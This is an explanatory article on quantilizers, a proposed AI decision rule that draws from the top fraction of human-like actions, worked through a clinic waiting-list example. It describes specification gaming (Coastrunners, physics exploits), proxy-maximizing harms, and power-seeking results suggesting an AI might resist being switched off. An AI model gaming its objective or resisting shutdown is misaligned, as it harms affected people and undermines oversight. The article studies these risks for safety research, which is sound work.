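# How quantilizers choose among human-like actions

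## The problem quantilizers were proposed to solve

A quantilizer is a proposed AI decision-maker that ranks the actions a trusted source, such as a human, might take, then picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction. Actions the source is more likely to take are more likely to be picked. Jessica Taylor worked out the idea in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. Her paper on it appeared at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix, Arizona, on February 13, 2016 (dblp, *AAAI Workshop*, 2016). Researchers have trained small approximations, but the quantilizer is still a theoretical design. LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* describes it as more a tool for thinking about a problem than something practical to build.

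The problem is what happens when a capable machine takes a written goal and pursues it as hard as it can.

### Actions, contexts and scores

An action here is anything the system can choose to do, from placing a single stock order to following a month-long trading plan. The context is the situation in which it chooses, including the information it has. For a trading program, that information might be current prices, the morning's news, the account balance and the client's instructions. Nobody can say for certain what a human trader would do in that context, but each option can be given a probability. For example, there might be a 60% chance that she leaves the portfolio alone, a 39% chance that she makes a modest trade, and a 1% chance that she does something more unusual. A list of all the possible actions, with probabilities that add up to 100%, is a probability distribution over actions.

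A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Actions rarely have certain results, so we usually score an action by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. For example, a trade with even odds of gaining $100 or losing $40 has an expected value of $30. When the values come from a utility function, their expected value is called expected utility, and standard decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility.

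An agent that follows this advice exactly is a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, treats the maximizer as the simplest model of optimization. It takes in a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the largest reward.

The number almost never measures everything people care about. Neth (2026) lists some familiar stand-ins in *Against Proxy Optimization*: people care about education and measure test scores, care about health and measure step counts, and care about welfare and measure GDP. Such a stand-in is called a proxy, and an action's proxy utility is the score the written-down function gives it. Neth thinks anyone who tries to apply decision theory faces a dilemma. A utility function that covers everything that matters is far too complicated to write down, while a narrow one, such as money,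 is easy to write down but leaves out most of what matters. Demski and Garrabrant add that people don't fully know what they want to begin with.

In the abstract of her paper, which MIRI's *New paper* reproduces in full, Taylor gives the example of an expected utility maximizer that is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. An ordinary investor's orders barely move prices, so money was a decent measure of success for the actions that the person who set the goal had in mind. It can stop being one when a system searches a much wider range of plans. One of those plans might earn a fortune by betting on a fall in prices and also happen to cause the fall. Even without malice or a bug, that plan would score very highly, because the score counts the money earned and not the damage to other people's pensions.

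### Why the top of the ranking is suspect

A proxy that leaves things out might still be good enough to guide decisions. Maximizing it is a particular problem because the highest-scoring action is the one where the proxy is least likely to be reliable.

The general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is popularly stated as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure." Demski and Garrabrant describe several mechanisms behind it, two of which matter most here. The milder one is statistical. Suppose a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the tall team will probably beat a random one, but it will be worse than its height suggests because the coach selected for height rather than skill. Scores for actions work the same way. Each score is the action's true worth plus some error, and the top-scoring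 action ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its error is large and positive. The more candidates are searched, the more the top score tends to come from error.

The other, worse mechanism is that a correlation between score and goal may hold only over the range of cases that anyone has looked at. *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor's January 2016 post, gives the example of a paperclip factory. The number of paperclips it makes tends to go with how useful it is to its owner, but a factory that made an extremely high number would probably be quite bad for the owner. Demski and Garrabrant stress that there may be little warning. The proxy can look entirely sound under weak optimization, then fail when a stronger search reaches cases where the correlation no longer holds. If that is right, a weak trading program's good behavior in tests is poor evidence about how a strong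 one with the same goal would behave.

Small versions of this problem occur in practice. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several examples. A program that learned the boat-racing game Coastrunners by trial and error got its best score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed evolved large legs and fell over. Other simulated swimmers and walkers drew free energy from errors in the physics engine. Carey calls this specification-gaming, and grants that designers sometimes like the creativity and can use what they learn to patch the score, though this is easier to accept when the stakes are as low as in a video game.

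El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* that whether maximizing a proxy backfires depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how common very large discrepancies are. When the gap has a long tail, pushing the measure up can damage the goal. Trading plans look like a long-tailed case, because nearly all of them do no harm that isn't reflected in the profit figure, but a handful could do an enormous amount.

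Neth reaches a compatible conclusion with a toy example. People care equally about happiness and beauty, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only happiness. The best achievable world has about 3.32 units of each, but maximizing the proxy raises happiness to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero. For a society that started with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, a disaster by that society's own values. If it had started with 2 of each, the total would have risen slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Neth derives a general condition from this. Maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing if something the proxy ignores is currently in good enough shape that reducing it to its minimum would be a net loss, however high the proxy score climbs. Optimizing a proxy less fully can still do a lot of good. An orderly stock market seems to meet the condition easily.

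A better score, such as one with a large penalty for crashes, would push the plan that crashes the market down the ranking. But another plan would then be at the top, and the score might leave out something important about that one too. Neth also considers a more relaxed approach, in which people let the system run, stop it when things start to get worse, and try again with an improved proxy. This seems sensible for public policy, where decline is often gradual. It is much less useful against a crash, which has already happened by the time anyone notices it, and it assumes that the AI system lets people switch it off.

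### Copying a person instead

At the opposite extreme, an imitator does not use the score. It draws its action from the distribution of what a human would do in the same context. If the human trader would leave the portfolio alone 60% of the time, so will the imitator.

Imitation has the advantage of picking up human caution without anyone having to specify it. Very few traders crash markets. Law or conscience stops some, but many more never think of it or wouldn't know how. These restraints all shape what traders do, so a faithful copy of their behavior includes them, while a measure of profit does not.

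But an imitator is only as good as the people it copies. It will panic and sell at the bottom about as often as they do, so it is only as safe as they are. It also won't find anything a human wouldn't have found. *When to use quantilization*, Carey's February 2019 post, calls imitation theoretically safe but notes that projects built on it can basically deliver only faster human thinking, not better thinking. An imitator asked for a cure for cancer would be, at best, a tireless oncologist. A maximizer with a crude enough score may instead choose the plan in MIRI's announcement, which lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness.

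There ought to be a system that is more useful than a copied human and less dangerous than a maximizer, but it is hard to specify what that system would do.

### Which good-enough action?

One old suggestion is to accept an option that is good enough. In 1956 Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for what people do when finding the best option is impractical. They set a level that they would accept and take an option that reaches it. Someone searching a haystack full of needles for one to sew on a patch uses the first that will do the job. Simon meant this largely as a description of how real decision-makers cope with limited information and problems too hard to solve exactly, and it is very plausible as a description.

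A rule that accepts any good-enough option is a flawed safety measure for a powerful machine. If a trading program is told that a 5% return is enough, an index fund may meet the target, but so does a plan that crashes the market. The rule doesn't distinguish between them, so the program's choice will depend on something else, such as which option its search finds first. This hardly matters for people, because the first options they think of are mostly ordinary, but a machine need not search in that order.

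MIRI's announcement raises a related objection, that a satisficer might build a maximizer. A satisficer aims only to reach some threshold, but handing the job to a maximizer is an excellent way to reach it, and the lower target would then add no safety.

Taylor's proposal keeps the modest goal and adds a probability distribution over actions. Someone supplies this reference distribution, which gives the probability of each action before any ranking and which people have some reason to trust. Her leading suggestion is to weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, discards all but the top fraction, and draws at random from the rest according to their reference probabilities. Among plans that make good money, it therefore picks ordinary ones more often than bizarre ones, because a human would be more likely to produce them.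 MIRI's announcement describes the result as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer.

A quantilizer draws at random from the better actions a human might take, rather than always taking the best one, because a human might, very occasionally, do almost anything. Suppose a trader would come up with a market-wrecking plan one time in a million, and that this plan also earns the most. A machine that takes the best plan would pick it every time, while one that draws at random from the top tenth would pick it about once in 100,000 tries. That is ten times as often as the trader would, but drawing from the top tenth can't make any plan more likely than that. Taylor showed that a limit of this kind holds for expected harm in general, so long as the harm meets certain assumptions.

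Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one in it. An apple taken at random is very likely safe, even if no one can vouch for any particular apple, whereas optimizing as hard as possible might mean choosing from only the bad ones. People therefore need to trust only the heap as a whole. Taylor's 2016 post makes much the same point about the utility function. The quantilizer's design assumes that this function is about right on average across the reference distribution, but that its errors may lie wherever they would do the most harm. This is a much weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere, and it suits the way people write goals, since they usually have ordinary actions in mind.

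It is less clear whether the proposal escapes the objection about building a maximizer. MIRI argues that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize, because a quantilizer will tend to avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under the reference distribution. Demski and Garrabrant are less hopeful, and say that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve the quantilizing procedure when it improves itself or builds new agents. Much seems to depend on the context. Constructing a powerful optimizer would be very odd for a doctor choosing a treatment, but it is close to what the job involves for a software engineer at a trading firm, so a distribution modelled on her would give that action a good deal of probability.

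Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. MIRI concedes in its own announcement that quantilization is no "magic bullet" and depends strongly on how people specify the distribution.

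## How a quantilizer ranks actions and draws one

A quantilizer needs a reference distribution γ, a proxy utility function U, and enough understanding of the situation to estimate each action's expected U. Its designers also choose q, the fraction of the reference probability it keeps. MIRI calls an agent that draws from the top 10% a 0.1-quantilizer. Carey calls q the "leniency", presumably because a high q allows more of the mediocre actions.

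The procedure is short:

1. Order the actions by expected U, best first.
2. Go down the list from the top, adding up the reference probabilities, until the total reaches q.
3. Discard everything below that point.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 100% again.
5. Draw one action at random using these new probabilities.

The running total usually doesn't land exactly on q. One action tends to straddle the cut-off, and the quantilizer keeps only as much of that action's probability as it needs to reach q. Call this the boundary action. In Carey's definition, the probability Q(a) that the quantilizer picks an action a is then:

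- Q(a) = γ(a)/q, if a ranks above the boundary action;
- Q(a) = 1 minus the sum of γ(b)/q over every action b that ranks above a, if a is the boundary action;
- Q(a) = 0, if a ranks below the boundary action.

Dividing by q makes every action above the boundary 1/q times as likely as it was for the human. The boundary action gets the remaining probability, which is never more than γ(a)/q. So no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, and the limit on expected harm depends on this cap.

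The "top 10%" is 10% of the probability, not 10% of the entries on a list. If the quantilizer counted entries, its behavior would depend on how finely the list divided the actions. Splitting "open in the evening" into "open on Tuesday evening" and "open on Thursday evening" adds an entry but leaves the total probability of opening in the evening unchanged.

### A clinic with a long waiting list

Suppose a clinic tells an AI assistant to shorten its waiting list. U scores each action by how much shorter the list gets. The reference probabilities describe how likely the clinic's human manager is to take each action, and we assume for now that they are exactly right. The hidden cost, c, is the harm that U leaves out, measured in the same units as U. Evening appointments would have some hidden cost in practice, such as tired staff, but we ignore it to keep the arithmetic simple.

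| Action | Human probability (γ) | U | Hidden cost (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the queue from the database | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Strike off patients who do not phone back within an hour | 0.01 | 90 | 200 |
| Send patients to a neighbouring clinic | 0.10 | 35 | 0 |
| Offer evening appointments | 0.40 | 20 | 0 |
| Make reminder calls | 0.30 | 12 | 0 |
| Change nothing | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the queue scores highest because it leaves the list empty, but the manager would never do it. On a very bad day, she might remove everyone who doesn't phone back within the hour. That would shorten the list a great deal, mostly by removing people who were at work or asleep.

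Now take q = 0.2. The assistant starts at the top of the table. Deletion adds nothing to the running total, because its probability is zero. Striking patients off brings the total to 0.01, and the neighbouring clinic brings it to 0.11. Evening appointments would take it to 0.51, which is too much, so they are the boundary action, and only 0.09 of their 0.40 fits. The assistant discards reminder calls and changing nothing. Dividing what remains by 0.2 gives these probabilities:

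- striking off: 0.01/0.2 = 0.05
- neighbouring clinic: 0.10/0.2 = 0.50
- evening appointments: 1 − 0.05 − 0.50 = 0.45

The expected U is 0.05 × 90 + 0.50 × 35 + 0.45 × 20 = 31. Striking off is the only one of these actions with a hidden cost, so the expected hidden cost is 0.05 × 200 = 10.

A strip of paper 100 centimetres long can represent the possible actions, ordered from best-scoring on the left to worst on the right. Each action takes up a length proportional to its human probability, so evening appointments take up 40 centimetres, striking off takes up one, and deletion has no width. The assistant cuts off the leftmost 20 centimetres, sticks a pin into that piece at random, and takes the action the pin lands on.

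The cut makes striking off and the neighbouring clinic each five times as likely as they were for the manager. Evening appointments rise only from 40% to 45%, because the cut removed part of their original probability.

### From imitation to strong selection

When q = 1, the assistant keeps the whole strip and imitates the manager exactly. As q falls, actions disappear from the bottom of the ranking. The assistant drops the option of doing nothing once q reaches 0.81, reminder calls at 0.51, and evening appointments at 0.11. At 0.01, it has only one action left.

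| Agent | Chance of striking off | Expected U | Expected hidden cost | U minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 1% | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 5% | 31 | 10 | 21 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | 20% | 46 | 40 | 6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100% | 90 | 200 | −110 |
| Maximizer | 0% | 100 | 100,000 | −99,900 |

Some selection benefits this clinic. Lowering q from 1 to 0.2 nearly doubles the expected U, from 16 to 31, and adds 8 to the hidden cost. Lowering it further to 0.05 adds another 15 to the expected U but 30 to the hidden cost, so the patients would be better off with the manager. At q = 0.01, the assistant always strikes people off.

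The clinic can't use the last column to choose q in advance because it doesn't know the hidden costs. If it did, it could include them in U.

In this example the expected hidden cost is proportional to 1/q. It is 2 for the manager, 10 at q = 0.2, and 40 at q = 0.05. This is the highest cost that the cap on probabilities allows, and it happens because the one harmful action that the manager might take is also her highest-scoring one. A harmful action need not score highly. If striking off had scored 5 instead of 90, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would have discarded it, and the expected hidden cost would have been zero.

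The quantilizer formula divides by zero at q = 0, so Carey considers what happens as q approaches zero. He finds that the quantilizer ends up with the best action in the support of the reference distribution, meaning the best action with more than zero probability. Quantilizers therefore cover the range from imitation to maximization, as people often say, only if the maximizer is limited to actions in that support. For the clinic, the best such action is striking off, and any q of 0.01 or less gives this result. No value of q, however small, leads the assistant to delete the queue, while a maximizer that considers every possible action deletes it immediately. The two agents' expected U differs by only 10 points, but their hidden costs differ by 99,800.

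### Ties

Two actions sometimes have the same expected U. The quantilizer needs a rule for ties only when the cut-off falls among the tied actions.

Suppose the manager's 40% chance of offering evening appointments is instead a 30% chance of offering evening appointments and a 10% chance of offering early-morning ones, and both score 20. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer still keeps only 0.09 of the probability at that score. Carey, following Taylor, lets the designer put tied actions in any order. If early mornings come first, the assistant offers them 45% of the time and never offers evenings. If evenings come first, it offers them 45% of the time and never offers early mornings.

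*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a definition that avoids this arbitrary choice. Under it, the quantilizer finds the score at the cut-off, then divides the remaining probability among all the actions with that score, in proportion to their reference probabilities. Evenings would get three quarters of the 45%, or about 34%, and early mornings about 11%.

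The expected U is 31 under all of these rules, since the tied actions have equal scores. The expected hidden harm could differ, though, if early mornings were bad for patients in a way that U leaves out. Splitting the room proportionally among the tied actions therefore seems better, as it keeps the assistant closer to what the manager would do.

The difference is largest when U is crude. If U gave every action the same score, a quantilizer using the proportional rule would behave exactly like the manager for any value of q, which is sensible when the score contains no information. Under an arbitrary ordering, it would pick from whichever fifth of her behavior was listed first. The cap of 1/q holds in either case, so ties can't invalidate the safety argument.

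### Only the order of the scores matters

A quantilizer uses U only to rank the actions. If striking off scored 9,000 instead of 90 and deletion still scored higher, the assistant with q = 0.2 would still choose striking off 5% of the time. Doubling all the scores, squaring them, or changing them in any other way that keeps the actions in the same order has no effect on the draw.

Even the order of the actions often doesn't affect their chances. If striking off scored 34, it would rank just below the neighbouring clinic. With q = 0.2, both actions would still fall entirely within the top 20%, so their chances would stay at 5% and 50%. But with q = 0.05, the neighbouring clinic would fill the whole top 5%, and the assistant would never strike anyone off.

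Among the actions it keeps in full, the quantilizer chooses in proportion to how often a human would take each one, regardless of score. Striking off scores more than twice as much as the neighbouring clinic, but the assistant is ten times as likely to choose the neighbouring clinic because the manager is ten times as likely to choose it.

Other rules for choosing at random don't have this property. The 2022 paper also defines a Boltzmann-rational agent, whose chance of picking an action grows exponentially with the action's score. If the clinic's assistant chose among the six actions in proportion to e^(U/10), it would delete the queue about 73% of the time. Doubling every score would raise this to about 88%. The paper's version of satisficing gives an equal chance to every action that reaches a fixed score. With a threshold of 30, the assistant would delete the queue one time in three.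 Neither rule takes into account how often a person would take each action.

A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, which is a good defense against the inflated scores that tend to collect at the top of a ranking. An error that makes a bad action look a million times better than everything else does no more damage than an error that just gets it into the top fraction.

The quantilizer also ignores real differences in quality. If the neighbouring clinic could clear the entire list with no downside for anyone, and its score were 89 rather than 35, the assistant with q = 0.2 would still choose evening appointments 45% of the time. Only lowering q would make it favor the better option more strongly, and that would also make striking off more likely.

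The numerical values of outcomes can still matter, because the quantilizer ranks actions by *expected* U, an average over outcomes. Suppose the neighbouring clinic scores 35 because it is equally likely to accept everyone, worth 70, or nobody, worth 0. If the designers took the square root of every outcome's value, the outcomes would stay in the same order. But the neighbouring clinic's average would fall to about 4.2, while evening appointments, which are certain to be worth 20, would get about 4.5 and rank higher. With q = 0.2, the assistant would then choose evening appointments 95% of the time and never use the neighbouring clinic. So designers can safely rescale the actions' final scores in any way that preserves their order, but rescaling the outcomes' values this way may change what the quantilizer does.

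Because the scores only determine the order of the actions, most of the caution has to come from the reference distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives some support for this. It shows that for most utility functions, in a sense the paper defines precisely, a quantilizer with a uniform reference distribution, where every option is equally likely, is more likely to choose from a larger set of options than from a smaller one of the same kind. The same is true of maximizers, satisficers and Boltzmann-rational agents. In the paper's Pac-Man example, these kinds of agents tend to stay alive at first for most reward functions, because survival leaves more possible futures open. A powerful AI that tended to keep its options open might resist being switched off. The theorem doesn't cover a reference distribution modelled on people, but it suggests that drawing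 at random from the top fraction isn't enough to make an agent cautious.

### Quantile maximization

Quantilizers are easy to confuse with quantile maximization, an older idea in economics. A quantile is a cut-off point in a distribution. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and a payoff has at least a 25% chance of being at or below its 0.25 quantile. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) describes a person who picks one quantile, works out its value for the uncertain payoff of each available action, and takes the action for which it is highest.

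For example, the neighbouring clinic has even odds of being worth 70 or 0, while evening appointments are certain to be worth 20. Someone who judges options by their 0.25 quantile values the clinic at 0 and prefers evening appointments, but someone who uses the 0.75 quantile values it at 70 and prefers the clinic. The choice of quantile therefore expresses an attitude to risk. In Rostek's model, a person who uses the lowest quantile considers only the worst possible outcome, and one who uses the highest considers only the best.

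A quantilizer's q is a fraction of the actions a human might take, whereas a quantile maximizer's cut-off is a point in the range of payoffs a single action might have. The quantile maximizer picks the action with the highest payoff at that point, without drawing at random or considering what a human would be likely to do. If deleting the queue is certain to score 100, every quantile of its payoff is 100, so a quantile maximizer in the clinic deletes the queue whatever its cut-off.

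Both ideas partly use order instead of size, which probably adds to the confusion. Rostek counts it as an advantage that quantile maximization works when outcomes have a rank but no meaningful numerical value, as with school grades from A to F. Taking the square root of every outcome's value can change a quantilizer's choice, as it did for the neighbouring clinic, but not a quantile maximizer's. But a quantile maximizer can be indifferent to disasters, since someone who goes by the median doesn't care how bad the worst 40% of outcomes are. A quantilizer that ranks by expected utility takes those outcomes into account, as long as U measures them.

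Quantile maximization remains an active subject, so it is easy to confuse with quantilization. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025) defines a "quantile agent" that compares two lotteries by comparing one representative option from each. This agent is not a quantilizer, and neither is the one in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (2025), which learns by trial and error to earn reward and aims for a high quantile of that reward.

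## What it means to draw on what a human would do

The clinic example took the manager's probabilities as given, but the assistant's designers need a way to get them. The suggestion that MIRI reports, to weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them, doesn't specify which human to model, what she knows when she chooses, or what counts as a single action. Different answers give different reference distributions, so assistants with the same U and the same q can behave very differently.

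### Whose behavior, and in what situation

Suppose nine of a region's ten clinic managers would never strike patients off the list for missing a call, and the tenth would do it 30% of the time. If the designers model one of the nine, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 never strikes anyone off. If they model the tenth, it always strikes patients off, because her 30% more than fills the top fifth. If they pool all ten, striking off has a reference probability of 3%, and the quantilizer does it 15% of the time.

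Pooling does worse here than picking one of the ten managers at random and quantilizing her behavior alone, which would lead to striking off only 10% of the time. Pooling looks more cautious because it seems to keep any single manager from dominating. But with a pooled distribution, the ranking selects among managers as well as actions, and the manager with the highest-scoring actions happens to be the reckless one. The cap of 1/q still holds, because 15% is exactly five times 3%, but it is relative to the behavior of the whole group, including the reckless manager.

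An expert is often a better model than a typical manager. Suppose a more experienced manager is no more likely to strike people off, but sends patients to the neighbouring clinic 25% of the time instead of 10%. Evening appointments then drop out of the top fifth, and the assistant uses the neighbouring clinic 95% of the time. Its expected U rises from 31 to about 38, while the expected hidden cost stays at 10. Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #48*, raises the hope that people might learn from powerful AI systems and become more capable while remaining as safe as they were, and that the next quantilizers could then draw on these people. It is uncertain whether people would remain as safe as they became more capable.

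The context matters as much as the person. Suppose the neighbouring clinic closed for repairs this morning, and a manager who knew this would offer evening appointments in the 10% of cases where she would otherwise have sent patients there. The assistant would then offer evening appointments 95% of the time and strike patients off 5% of the time, for an expected U of 23.5. If the designers leave the closure out of both the context and the estimates of U, the assistant sends patients to the closed clinic half the time.

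More information isn't always safer. Suppose the context includes the fact that an inspector will arrive on Friday and look only at the length of the list. That might raise the manager's chance of striking patients off the list from 1% to 10%, and the assistant's from 5% to 50%. The prediction of the manager's behavior could be perfectly accurate, but the manager it describes would be frightened, and the designers probably wanted a calm one.

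### Prompting a model for a good person

Nobody knows how to write down a trustworthy distribution by hand for a complicated task, and most clinic managers haven't left enough records for anyone to model them individually. A more practical approach is to train a generative model, which learns to produce text resembling its training data, on a large amount of human writing. The designers can then pick out the kind of human they want with a prompt. The reference distribution for a task becomes:

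γ_task(action) = P(action | a good human attempts the task)

The vertical bar means "given that." For the clinic, the designers might write the opening of a document in which a kind and conscientious manager explains how she shortened her waiting list, and have the model continue it. Each continuation describes one possible action. The quantilizer ranks these by U and draws from the top fraction as before. Because it draws from the learned model γ̂ rather than γ itself, errors in that model are a further problem.

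This seems doable with language models, and the designers don't have to define goodness. But a manager who only thinks she is good could write the same opening. Suppose 5% of the managers who might write it are like this, and they strike patients off 20% of the time, while the others never do. That would produce the 1% in the original table, which a quantilizer with q = 0.2 turns into 5%. Adding more virtuous adjectives to the prompt may not help much, because people who are wrong about their own virtue use those adjectives too. Asking only for kinds of people who are common in the training data might be more reliable, but it also limits how exceptional the person can be.

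This limit matters because a random good person isn't very powerful. With q = 1, the system is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because hardly anyone could do either.

The designers could say in the prompt that the person is one of the best scientists alive. This should produce better work, but it also makes bad outcomes more likely. A brilliant biologist might invent a technology that does enormous good but unintentionally makes pandemics easier to engineer. Anything that makes people more capable, not just AI, carries some of this risk. Lowering q has the same effect. The more continuations the system searches, the more likely it is to settle on the work of a biologist more capable than any who exists, or of a real one on her best day. Worse, it might settle on text that an AI system posing as a biologist would write.

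Conditioning on a prompt may also weaken a quantilizer's safety guarantees. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, treats a text generator such as GPT-3 as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. On this view the guarantees are very weak, because that probability is tiny. To condition on a prompt, the model keeps only the documents that begin with it and divides their probabilities by the probability of the prompt. If one human document in a million begins that way, conditioning can make a particular document up to a million times as likely as it was in human writing generally. Adding a quantilizer with q = 0.2 could make it five million times as likely.

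How worrying this is depends on which distribution people trust. If they have good reason to trust what conscientious clinic managers do, the prompt doesn't weaken their assurance and the cap is still 5. If they trust only human writing as a whole, because most of it is harmless, a rare prompt removes nearly all of that assurance before the quantilizer ranks anything. The second position seems closer to what a designer with an ordinary language model could justify. She can inspect samples from the prompted model, but she can't learn much about rare actions from a modest number of them.

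### When the prediction is too good

A phrase like "a good clinic manager" fits many people on many days, so it leads to a spread of actions. Designers who model one particular manager on one particular morning may get hardly any spread.

A reader raised this problem in the comments on Shah's newsletter. A machine learning model that predicts a person very well should assign almost all the probability to one specific action, which leaves a quantilizer almost nothing to select from. A less accurate model will spread the probability more widely, but that spread mostly reflects the properties of the algorithm rather than those of the person.

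The limit is severe. Suppose the model gives probability p = 0.99 to offering evening appointments, and q = 0.1. The assistant is most likely to do something else if every other action scores higher. But those actions together have a probability of only 0.01, which becomes 0.01/0.1 = 0.10 after dividing by q. So the assistant departs from the predicted action at most 10% of the time, whatever U is. In general, the limit is (1 − p)/q.

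Such an assistant is hardly more useful than an imitator. If the remaining 1% is all for the neighbouring clinic, the imitator's expected U is 20.15 and the quantilizer's is 21.5. The assistant would need q = 0.02 to depart from the prediction half the time, and q = 0.01 or less to depart from it every time. At q = 0.01, the cap allows any action to become 100 times as likely as it was for the manager. The designers would have given up most of their protection to select among actions she would almost never take.

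A less accurate predictor gives the quantilizer a wider range of actions to choose from, but the added actions may be worthless. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a human and an AI that can both solve Sudoku puzzles, though the AI can't solve them the way the human does. When the AI trains a distribution to imitate how the human fills in the grid, samples from that distribution usually fail to solve the puzzle. If only one sample in 10,000 succeeded, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would succeed at most once in 1,000 attempts, even though both the human and the AI can solve the puzzle.

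The human could try to help by being unpredictable on purpose, perhaps by rolling dice. The reader raised this possibility but couldn't see how the human was supposed to do it. She would need to know which actions deserve some probability, and how much, which is what the designers hoped to learn from her.

Shah concedes that he has no great answer, but he suggests varying the person's starting state. There are many plans she could have followed but didn't, often because she didn't happen to think of them rather than because she judged them bad. The designers could therefore use a very good predictor to predict what she would do from many slightly different starting states. If she is choosing from a list, they could vary the order or presentation of the options. If she is in a physical setting, they could make the room slightly warmer or colder, or suppose that some random words had just crossed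 her mind. The distribution over starting states then produces a distribution over actions.

For the clinic, the predictor might model 100 versions of the morning, in which the manager reads her messages in different orders. In 40 of them she starts with a nurse's note about working late and offers evening appointments, and in 10 she starts with an email from the neighbouring clinic. The spread of actions comes from the manager's own judgment in slightly different situations, so the designers have some reason to trust it.

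Shah admits that every such variation causes trouble in some cases. If the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket, changing the temperature of the room will make her decision worse. He thinks the variations would be fine in most cases, especially if designers chose different ones for different domains. Designers need a variation that changes which options occur to her without changing how well she judges them, and it isn't obvious how to check this. Imagining the manager after a sleepless night would add variety, but some of the added actions would be bad ones, such as striking patients off the list.

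The dilemma may also be less severe than it looks. A perfect predictor puts all its probability on a single action only if the context contains nearly everything that determines the choice. If the context contains only the length of the list, the budget and the number of staff, even a perfect predictor should spread its probability over the actions of the many managers, on many mornings, who fit that description. That spread reflects real differences among managers, not defects in the algorithm. But the designers have to decide what to leave out of the context, and if they leave out who the manager is, the predictor will again give some probability to what the reckless tenth manager would do.

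### What counts as one action

The designers also have to decide how finely to describe the actions. Splitting an action in two leaves its total probability under the human distribution unchanged, but it can change how likely the quantilizer is to choose each action if the two versions have different scores.

In the clinic's table, reminder calls have a probability of 0.30 and a score of 12, so the assistant with q = 0.2 discards them. Suppose the manager makes two kinds of reminder call. She makes ordinary calls 28% of the time, with a score of 8. The other 2% of the time, she falsely threatens patients with a large fee, which scares so many of them off the list that the score is 68. The average score for reminder calls is still 12. But if the designers list the two kinds separately, the threatening calls rank just below striking patients off, and the assistant makes them 10% of the time,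 whereas it never makes them when all reminder calls are listed as one action.

Coarse descriptions aren't automatically safer. With a larger q, the assistant might choose "make reminder calls," and someone or something would still have to decide what to say on the phone. If a human decides, the threats stay about as rare as they were among her calls, but if a maximizer does, every call could be a threat. A coarse description also prevents the quantilizer from favoring the better versions of an action. The designers therefore need to describe actions finely enough that whoever carries them out has no dangerous decisions left to make.

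Describing actions in fine detail raises another objection. A superintelligent system could think up thousands of trivial variations on one effective and dangerous plan. If each variation counts as a separate action, it seems they could crowd all other actions out of the top fraction.

If a quantilizer weights actions by human probability, splitting an action into many variants doesn't change how often the quantilizer chooses it, for the same reason that listing Tuesday and Thursday evenings separately made no difference. The assistant might distinguish 1,000 ways of striking patients off that differ only in the wording of the letter. Their probabilities still add up to the manager's 1%, so with q = 0.2 the assistant still strikes patients off 5% of the time.

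Probabilities also add up across plans that differ in substance, which is less comforting. If there are 1,000 separate ways to wreck a clinic and the manager has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting each, her total chance of wrecking it is one in a thousand. Before dismissing each plan as too unlikely to matter, the designers have to consider how many such plans there are.

### A uniform distribution instead of a human one

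The objection about variants is correct for a uniform distribution, which gives every entry on the list the same probability. If the list contains the 1,000 versions of striking patients off and the clinic's four milder options, but not deletion, its top fifth is about 201 entries, all of them ways of striking patients off. A system that invents its own candidate plans and picks at random from the best-scoring tenth has the same weakness, because it gives each plan equal weight regardless of how likely a person would be to follow it.

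A uniform distribution is also a poor source of useful actions. Suppose people steering a humanoid robot with a joystick make coffee about half the time. If U ranks successful attempts above failed ones, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 that draws on their behavior will succeed every time, assuming the model and the ranking are accurate. But if it draws uniformly from all motor commands, nearly every draw will leave the robot twitching on the floor. To get any coffee, the designers would have to make q so small that the robot would be close to maximizing.

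The uniform case is also where the power-seeking results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* apply to quantilizers. The core of the argument is counting how many utility assignments lead a maximizer to each choice. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so a maximizer stays alive in those four.

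A quantilizer with a uniform distribution and q = 0.5 chooses its top-ranked outcome with probability two thirds and its second-ranked outcome with probability one third. It is therefore more likely to die than to survive in the same two cases, and more likely to survive in the other four.

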